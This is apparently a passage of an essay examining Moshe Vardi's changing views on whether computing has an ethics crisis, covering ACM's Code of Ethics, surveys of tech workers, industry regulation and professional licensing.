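The early responses were friendly. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes ethical norms for artificial intelligence, agreed that computing needed proper policies. When Governing republished *Cars are regulated for safety*, its editor praised regulators' slow, issue-by-issue approach to cars. Neither questioned the analogy, which has a flaw. The new ethics courses were for people who design software, and their counterparts in the car industry are engineers, not drivers. Engineers' ethics affect whether safety and pollution laws work. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The law already forbade this, but regulators did not expose it until 2015, after the company had sold millions of cars.

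Moral outrage and law also worked together in the history of car safety. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and the group's campaign helped bring in stricter laws across the United States. Vardi listed drunk-driving laws among the policies that saved lives, yet he offered public policy as the remedy "rather than an ethics outrage".

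Outrage matters even more because, as Vardi wrote in the column, the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for decades. Lobbying is also legal and profitable, so by his own reasoning companies will not stop because of scruples. Overcoming it takes pressure from elsewhere, and angry voters and employees are obvious candidates.

Some of the conduct in the Cambridge Analytica scandal was illegal. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of breaking a 2012 order on privacy. Vardi's premise that the conduct was legal holds for most targeted advertising, but this scandal was partly a failure to obey and enforce existing rules.

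The best case against the column came from teachers of computer ethics, though they were not answering Vardi directly. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder wrote in How We Get To Next that she had heard the same complaint about unethical programmers everywhere after the scandal. She wanted ethics taught inside technical courses. In The Nation's *Fixing Tech's Ethics Problem Starts in the Classroom*, the computer scientist Evan Peck explained that students in separate ethics classes debate dilemmas but never practice turning values into code. On this view, ethics teaching gives programmers not only a conscience but also a skill that Vardi's own proposals depend on, because somebody has to know how to check whether a sentencing program is fair.

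It is less clear whether the teaching changes what people do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier studies, most of which measured only students' interest and confidence. In one pair of studies, an ethics module raised first-year students' scores, but further modules in the same term did not raise them more, and the scores fell again between terms. Vardi's doubts about ethics courses are better supported than his comparison with drivers.

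### "I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis"

Vardi still held his position in June 2022. In the slides for *Ethics Washing in AI*, he imagined sending Google's founders to an "ethics boot-camp" and asked whether they would then give up targeted advertising. He also cited the researcher Ben Wagner, who had argued that talk of ethics offers companies an easy alternative to regulation.

Vardi's emphasis had changed by about 2023, when he gave a talk called *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*. He still thought that profits drive corporations and that nobody should expect them to act ethically, but he now added that "we should expect people to act ethically". He told the story of Ender again, this time to ask what computing professionals owe society. The story fits his earlier view better, because Ender's commanders deceive him and so deserve most of the blame.

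In January 2025 Vardi published *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*. He stood by his call for laws and regulation and retracted only his claim that computing had no ethics crisis. He explained that he had become dramatically more anxious about the harm from computing. In five years of columns he had written that technology companies were too powerful, that their business models were unethical, and that computing had blood on its hands. But he had never asked whether it was ethical to work for Big Tech companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon.

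After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, John Naughton, an Irish academic who writes for the British newspaper The Observer, had already asked whether engineers at Facebook and Google really believed they were making the world a better place, in *The ethics of working for surveillance capitalists*. Vardi's standard for answering was the opening principle of ACM's Code of Ethics, that computing professionals should support the public good. He accepted that people must balance this against their own interests and that making a profit can serve the public. But he denied that markets always serve the public, citing climate change as a market failure.

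Vardi's claim about workers, which he made only at the end of the column, turns a policy crisis into an ethics crisis. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely understand a truth if their pay depends on not understanding it, and said he believed that most Big Tech workers were not asking themselves hard questions. Rising harm does not by itself explain his change of mind. Under the 2019 argument, a doubling of car deaths would have justified stricter traffic laws but not ethics lessons.

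### Tobacco and Uber

Vardi used Big Tobacco as an extreme case. He thought most people would agree that tobacco companies harm the public and that working for them is unethical. The example shows that a job can be legal and still be wrong, a point the 2019 column had left out. But we can conclude little from it about Google or Amazon, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas a large technology company may run a map service, a video site and an advertising business, with very different effects.

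The history of smoking also supports Vardi's earlier view. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12 percent in 2022. Taxes, smoking bans, limits on advertising, lawsuits and public health warnings brought the number down, and there is little sign that tobacco workers' scruples contributed. Before Vardi made the comparison with tobacco, the developer and activist Aral Balkan (2021) wrote that Big Tech was following Big Tobacco's "rule book". He drew a different lesson than Vardi, blaming the companies for creating certain jobs as part of their lobbying and public relations but declining to blame the people who took them.

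Vardi's other example was Uber under its co-founder Travis Kalanick. He quoted a Wired article that said the company had dodged regulations, neglected safety and tolerated widespread sexual harassment. According to Vardi, many employees knew and stayed. He wrote that no whistleblower exposed the company's misdeeds until 2022, when one leaked more than 124,000 files to The Guardian.

Vardi's account of Uber leaves out the best-known act of conscience there. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who ignored her complaints. Uber hired outside lawyers to investigate and fired more than 20 people, and Kalanick resigned as chief executive that June. Fowler's case supports Vardi's belief that individuals matter, but it weakens his claim that the workforce was silent. Uber also doesn't fit his 2019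 argument about legal businesses well, because it was breaking the law in many cities.

When Vardi addressed whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, he answered, "It depends," and the only factor he named was the public good. A commenter under theodp's *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?* suggested asking whether a company's business model relies on harming its customers or whether others merely misuse its products. Surely it also matters what the employee does there, what she knows, and whether she could find other work. An engineer who tunes Instagram to hold teenagers' attention bears more responsibility than one who repairs Meta's payroll system.

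### Do the two columns contradict each other?

Vardi wrote in 2019 that the crisis was "not an ethics crisis" and in 2025 that it was, but his reasons for the two diagnoses hardly conflict. In 2019 he argued that companies will not give up profits for the sake of ethics, and he still thinks so. In 2025 he argued that the people who work for these companies should ask whether they are doing right. He could have held both views in 2019, when he did not discuss employees.

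The two positions are in tension in practice, however, and Vardi has explained why. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (Vardi and Steffen, 2025), he said that industries avoid regulation by presenting society-wide problems as "matters of personal choice". His example was plastic, which companies encourage people to recycle although hardly anyone can avoid buying it. The same objection applies to asking each engineer to examine her conscience, because if she quits, Google can hire somebody else. Later in the interview, he said that responsible technology requires putting "the responsibility on people". The two remarks are consistent if employees use their influence to demand better laws, but Vardi did not make that connection in the 2025 column.

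### Do tech workers ask themselves hard questions?

Vardi offered no data on what Big Tech workers think, and his impression seems to come from long experience. He told Communications of the ACM that many of his students go to Silicon Valley, where a new graduate may earn more than an assistant professor. After one of his talks on automation and jobs, a listener warned him that such talks would be "bad for funding". But he also said that some students in his ethics course had written moving essays about discovering that technology was not purely good.

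In *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) surveyed 1,010 British tech workers for the think tank Doteveryone. Of these, 28 percent had seen their employer make a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Of those who had, 51 percent raised it with colleagues, 47 percent raised it with a manager or the personnel department, 18 percent left the company, and only 10 percent did nothing. Among people working on artificial intelligence, 59 percent had seen such a decision, and 27 percent of those had left.

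These figures suggest that workers do ask questions, but the evidence has limits. The respondents worked throughout the British economy, mostly outside Big Tech, and people tend to remember their own conduct favorably. When asked how best to make companies take responsibility, more of them chose government regulation than any other method, and only 2 percent chose a voluntary oath. In effect, they agreed with the column Vardi had published a few months earlier.

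Speaking up often achieves little. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed a non-representative sample of 217 software practitioners in several parts of the world. About 57 percent saw ethical problems in their employer's software, and 38 percent of those who answered the question said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. Among those who saw problems, a quarter could rarely or never intervene. About 27 percent said that telling senior colleagues about problems rarely or never changed the product.

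The strongest support for Vardi comes from Abdalla and colleagues' survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from universities that taught some ethics of artificial intelligence. Asked to rank six factors in choosing a job, they put pay first and ethics last. About 65 percent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among students who were told that a company did something they had objected to, only 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply there. The sample is small, and the study had no comparison group without ethics teaching.

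The students' explanations do not quite fit the line from Sinclair, because many understood the conflict. One wrote that more money means "further compromised morals. Unfortunately". Others said they needed any job they could get, that every large company does something wrong, or that someone else would do the work. They also underestimated how concerned their peers were. While 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades privacy, only 1 percent thought that people in their field generally were. If that is typical, many workers may keep quiet because they think they are alone, and the open discussion Vardi wants could help.

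In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop artificial intelligence for weapons. It gave up legal and profitable business under moral pressure, seven months before Vardi called it unreasonable to expect a company to do so. But Fortune (2019) reported that some tech employees who spoke out had seen or experienced retaliation, and Vardi has often cited Google's 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethics research, after a dispute over a critical paper.

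Results since then have been mixed. In August 2025 Microsoft fired employees who had occupied its president's office to protest its work for the Israeli military. A month later it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that, according to The Guardian, had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, a month after Vardi's column appeared. No law had required the company to make or keep that promise.

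## What does Vardi ask of computing professionals and of ACM?

Google could drop its promise about weapons because the promise was voluntary. A profession can instead write rules for its members and punish those who break them. ACM has such rules in its Code of Ethics, and Vardi has increasingly based his argument on them.

### What the Code requires and whom it binds

ACM adopted the current Code in 2018 to replace one from 1992. It opens with a duty to reflect on the wider effects of one's work and to support the public good consistently. Its general principles include avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, and its more technical ones include building secure systems. Leaders have special duties to make the public good "the central concern during all professional computing work" and to check whether people in their organization meet their social responsibilities. In Xconomy's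 *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, said that company leaders and programmers should ask whether to help with things that are bad for society, and that under the Code the answer is no "a thousand times".

ACM (1992) addressed its earlier Code to its own members. The new Code's drafters wrote in Communications of the ACM that they meant "computing professional" broadly, to include students, managers and teachers. But ACM enforces the Code only against members, and most people who write software aren't members.

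Under the procedure ACM used in 2022, a person normally had 180 days after a violation to complain. The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decided whether to pursue the complaint. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM in between. A member who contested a penalty could get a hearing before ACM's governing Council, where three quarters of all Council members had to vote for the penalty. SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, warns that offenders may also lose the right to receive awards.

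ACM seldom uses this complaints process. A committee reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints under the Code each year, of which 2 to 5 fall within its scope and include enough evidence to investigate. ACM receives about 100 complaints a year about publications, including complaints of plagiarism. It keeps most proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever punished anyone for building a harmful product.

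The procedure is also poorly suited to corporate conduct. ACM's officials may decline a complaint if another organization has a greater interest in the matter, or if the matter is already under litigation or government investigation. A complaint against a Meta executive over Instagram would probably meet both conditions. It might also come too late, since several of the internal documents that Frances Haugen released in 2021 dated from 2019.

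### Executives, awards and Google's money

In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, a March 2022 column, Vardi asked what the Code means for the people who run such companies. He argued that surveillance capitalism is legal but that showing it supports the public good would be "extremely difficult". ACM had begun requiring anyone who nominates or endorses a candidate for an award to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has never violated the Code. If running a surveillance business violates the Code, nobody could honestly nominate the executives who do it.

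Vardi did not go as far as that conclusion, but he asked how the standard should apply to the companies' officers and technical leaders and called for "difficult and nuanced conversations" about it. The question is awkward for ACM because some of its leaders are also leaders in the industry. Vinton Cerf, a vice president of Google, was ACM's president from 2012 to 2014. In 2019 ACM gave a share of the Turing Award to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, for research that went back to the 1980s. It is unclear whether people nominating someone in a similar job today would have to count the job against the candidate.

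Vardi's claim about the public good is the weak point in his case because he asserted it more than he argued for it. Google's advertising pays for search and maps that billions of people use for free, and a defender of the business would count those as public goods. Vardi's case would be stronger if it concerned particular decisions. The Code's duties for leaders, which he did not cite, could be used to judge such decisions. An executive who knew of the warnings from Myanmar and left Facebook with one Burmese-speaking moderator is easier to fault under those duties than one who only sold advertisements.

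Vardi also pointed out that Google funds the Turing Award's $1 million prize. The only part of ACM he knew of that had seriously discussed its ties to such companies was its conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the company dismissed Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, both leaders of its ethics research. ACM cannot easily judge the conduct of executives whose company pays for its highest honor, and this is a better reason to refuse Google's money than any effect on Google's behavior, which would be small.

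When theodp (2022) posted the column on Slashdot, one commenter said he would listen to ACM's moral positions once it stopped depending on expensive publications. Another described working for a maker of surveillance cameras that cut off a government customer for misusing its equipment and then left the business. The company shed three quarters of its staff and failed in the credit crisis of 2008. This anonymous story can't be checked, but if true, it shows that companies sometimes give up profits on principle, and why few of them try.

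Vardi had made a more concrete proposal in March 2020, according to a summary in Communications of the ACM. He wanted ACM to add the words "for the public good" to its stated purpose of advancing computing as a science and a profession. In *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM after the release of ChatGPT, he urged his colleagues to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and accept responsibility themselves, "starting with ACM".

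### What individuals should do

Vardi developed this idea in his paper for ECBS 2023, a conference on the engineering of computer-based systems. He argued that academics share the responsibility because companies build on their research and hire their students. This partly explains why, in January 2024, he accused a whole profession of having blood on its hands. By the same reasoning, however, a mathematics teacher whose former students work on Instagram would share responsibility for it.

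In *Mind the Gap*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2022) argues more carefully for a similar conclusion, that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbor's window may have done nothing wrong, but she should still apologize and help repair it. On this view, an engineer can owe people help in fixing a system without having "blood on her hands". But the duty covers only systems that she helped design, so it still doesn't reach everyone in computing.

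Vardi's model for acting together is Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group that opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. CPSR argued that nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for the job. It later took up other issues and dissolved in 2013. Its founders began organizing in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war, before Reagan announced the plan in 1983, although Vardi wrote that the plan prompted the group's creation.

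CPSR's members could speak with authority because they knew the limits of software better than generals and politicians did. Nobody could test the system in a real nuclear war, so nobody could be confident that it would work the first time. The precedent is misleading in that programmers have no comparable authority on whether targeted advertising damages democracy. But it is a good one in that they can explain what a company's software collects and what it is built to maximize, which outsiders often don't know.

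In his July 2024 Communications of the ACM column, "Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?", Vardi argued that individual conscience is not enough. He compared the risks of artificial intelligence to climate change, which people cannot stop by acting alone. Academic researchers are comfortable with the Code, he wrote, but researchers in industry work for companies that usually put profit first. He therefore wanted a professional society to "pick up the baton" from CPSR and convene a discussion about the future of artificial intelligence.

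This partly answers the objection that Google can replace any engineer who quits, since it could not easily replace a large part of the profession. But Vardi also showed how hard the profession would be to organize. Several societies run the main conferences on artificial intelligence, and attempts to bring two of them together failed. He wrote that ACM is widely thought to have "lost" the field years ago. One reader, Norberto Patrignani, who teaches computer ethics in Turin and serves on ACM's ethics committee, offered to help restart CPSR.

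Vardi recommends that individuals adopt a habit from the Amish, North American Christian communities known for avoiding much modern technology. He told Communications of the ACM that the Amish are not against technology, but that their elders first ask what a new device would do to the community. The Amish reject cars because they would let people live farther apart. They allow cellphones because they help people talk to one another, but they do not allow smartphones or social media.

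Vardi rightly doubted that computing could copy this system. An Amish church has shared values, leaders who can decide and the power to exclude members who disobey. Computing professionals have none of these to the same degree, and their products reach billions of people who never agreed to any common values. But Vardi thinks professionals can at least stop to ask the question, "What will be the impact?"

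Vardi tries to teach this sense of responsibility at Rice, where he helped design a course on the ethics of technology. Instead of taking a final exam, each student writes an essay on their personal response to the idea of professional social responsibility. The assignment suits Vardi's view that responsibility belongs to people, because students have to write about themselves and can't just criticize Facebook. But they know their teacher's opinions, and even a moving essay is weak evidence of what its author will do when offered a job.

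### Does reading the Code change decisions?

Vardi ended the ECBS paper by asking how to be an ethical technologist. He answered by repeating the opening of the Code almost word for word.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether such reminders work by repeating an earlier experiment on ethical behavior with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who read 11 short scenarios about dilemmas at work and said what they would do. Telling some of them to consider the Code had no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university, that keeping the Code up to date was admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behavior.

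The Code may still have some influence despite this result. If the two groups were equal in size and half of each chose the more ethical answer, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points on any one scenario. A smaller effect could therefore go unnoticed, although combining all 11 scenarios makes the test more sensitive. The experiment also measured only what people said after reading the Code once, not the effects of years of discussion among colleagues or a real threat of punishment.

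The same data tentatively support Vardi's style of argument. Participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it (Never Work in Theory, 2022). Vardi's columns are full of such stories, while the Code consists of general principles. However, the sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow news about ethics may already have cared more about ethics.

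The way computing work is divided may also make a code of ethics easy to ignore. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 artificial intelligence engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers build systems from existing modules that many different people work on, and they often didn't see the questions in ethical guidelines as theirs to answer. Telling them to consider the public good accomplishes little unless someone also decides who must check the finished product.

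### Who decides what the public good is?

Alexander Simonelis, an ACM member in Montreal, objected to the whole approach while ACM was drafting the 2018 Code. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, he complained that the draft would require members to protect privacy without being lawyers and to ensure the public good "while not being elected leaders". He wrote that ACM was "a computing society, not a society of activists for social justice", and that the draft neglected security, which he thought was probably the field's greatest ethical problem.

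Catherine Flick and Keith Miller, who had worked on the draft, replied that he had misread it. They said that computing professionals can help lawyers and politicians, who do not always understand complicated computer systems. They added that everyone understands ideas such as harm, dignity and safety, and that computing professionals can apply them in their technical decisions.

Their reply works well for a decision such as how much personal data a program should store, but less well for Vardi's claim that an entire legal business model is against the public good. ACM's members disagree about that claim, and nobody elected them to settle it. Simonelis's alternative would not have solved the problem either, because the 1992 Code already required members to contribute to society and human well-being. It is more defensible for professionals to explain harms, refuse to take part in serious ones,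 and let legislators decide which businesses are legal. Vardi's columns on regulation are compatible with this position.

### A profession without licenses

ACM's harshest penalty, expulsion, does not stop anyone from writing software. By contrast, American states license doctors and the civil engineers who approve plans for buildings and bridges, and can bar them from practicing. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri took away the licenses of two engineers responsible for the design.

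A license also protects a professional who says no. If an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, her employer needs another licensed engineer to approve it, and that person would also risk losing their license. A programmer who refuses to build a feature has no such protection.

Computing has had chances to adopt licensing. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but in 1999 ACM's Council opposed the idea as premature and unlikely to improve software. An American licensing exam for software engineers, first offered in 2013, drew 81 candidates in all before the examiners dropped it in 2019. Few people have a reason to get a license, since most employers don't require one.

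The comparison with engineering has limits, however. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who design cars often have no license. A licensing board would need to define bad practice, which raises the same difficulty as deciding when a software maker should be liable for a defect. Boards also mostly punish incompetence, fraud and negligence, whereas the engineers who tune Instagram to hold attention are very good at their jobs. A board could discipline them only if lawmakers or the profession first decided that this work was wrong.

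### Vardi's position in 2026

In July 2026, Vardi addressed ACM's new leaders, who had taken office on the first of the month, in "Whither Computing?" (Communications of the ACM). He wrote that the public had come to see the industry as "evil" and cited a survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence. He called this an image crisis and asked ACM for a "deep conversation" about what it now means to advance computing as a science and a profession. His model was the task force on offshoring that he had helped lead two decades earlier.

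The column is milder than the one from March 2022. It does not mention the Code, Google's money or the conduct of executives, and an industry's image is not a reliable guide to whether it has done wrong or is doing harm. Vardi had also asked for conversations in 2022 and 2024. The offshoring task force had an easier subject, because its members wanted to know whether their own jobs were safe. A task force on responsibility would have to judge the companies that employ many of its members, and it would need specific questions, such as whether ACM should keep taking Google's money.

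In the same issue, James Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, raised a more basic doubt, arguing that ACM is no longer really a professional society but a publisher. Dues brought in 6 percent of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, while its digital library of research papers brought in 77 percent. He had not seen ACM's name in the recent debates about artificial intelligence. If Larus is right, ACM has the most power over academics, who need to publish, and little over the executives Vardi worries about. But judging by his figures, ACM could probably take a stand that offended some members without losing much revenue, as long as it kept the volunteers who run its journals and conferences.

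In October 2026 Vardi spoke to Avi Blizovsky (2026) of Hayadan, an Israeli science website. He distinguished a company's incentive to increase its profits from society's decision about which goals deserve investment. He wanted companies to say which problems they were trying to solve, and said he would support a goal such as curing cancer "with twenty fingers". This is close to his 2019 view that society should set limits through law. He did not mention ACM or its Code to Blizovsky.

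He also admitted that some of his own predictions had failed. He had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs to artificial intelligence and mathematicians among the last, but driverless cars spread more slowly than he expected, and young mathematicians were already worrying about their future. If Vardi can get the order wrong after studying the subject for years, an engineer may also misjudge the impact of her product. The Amish do not rely only on foresight. Churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones in the home around 1910, after some families had installed them. Computing professionals could likewise study a product after its release and press for changes, but outside researchers would need data that companies seldom share.
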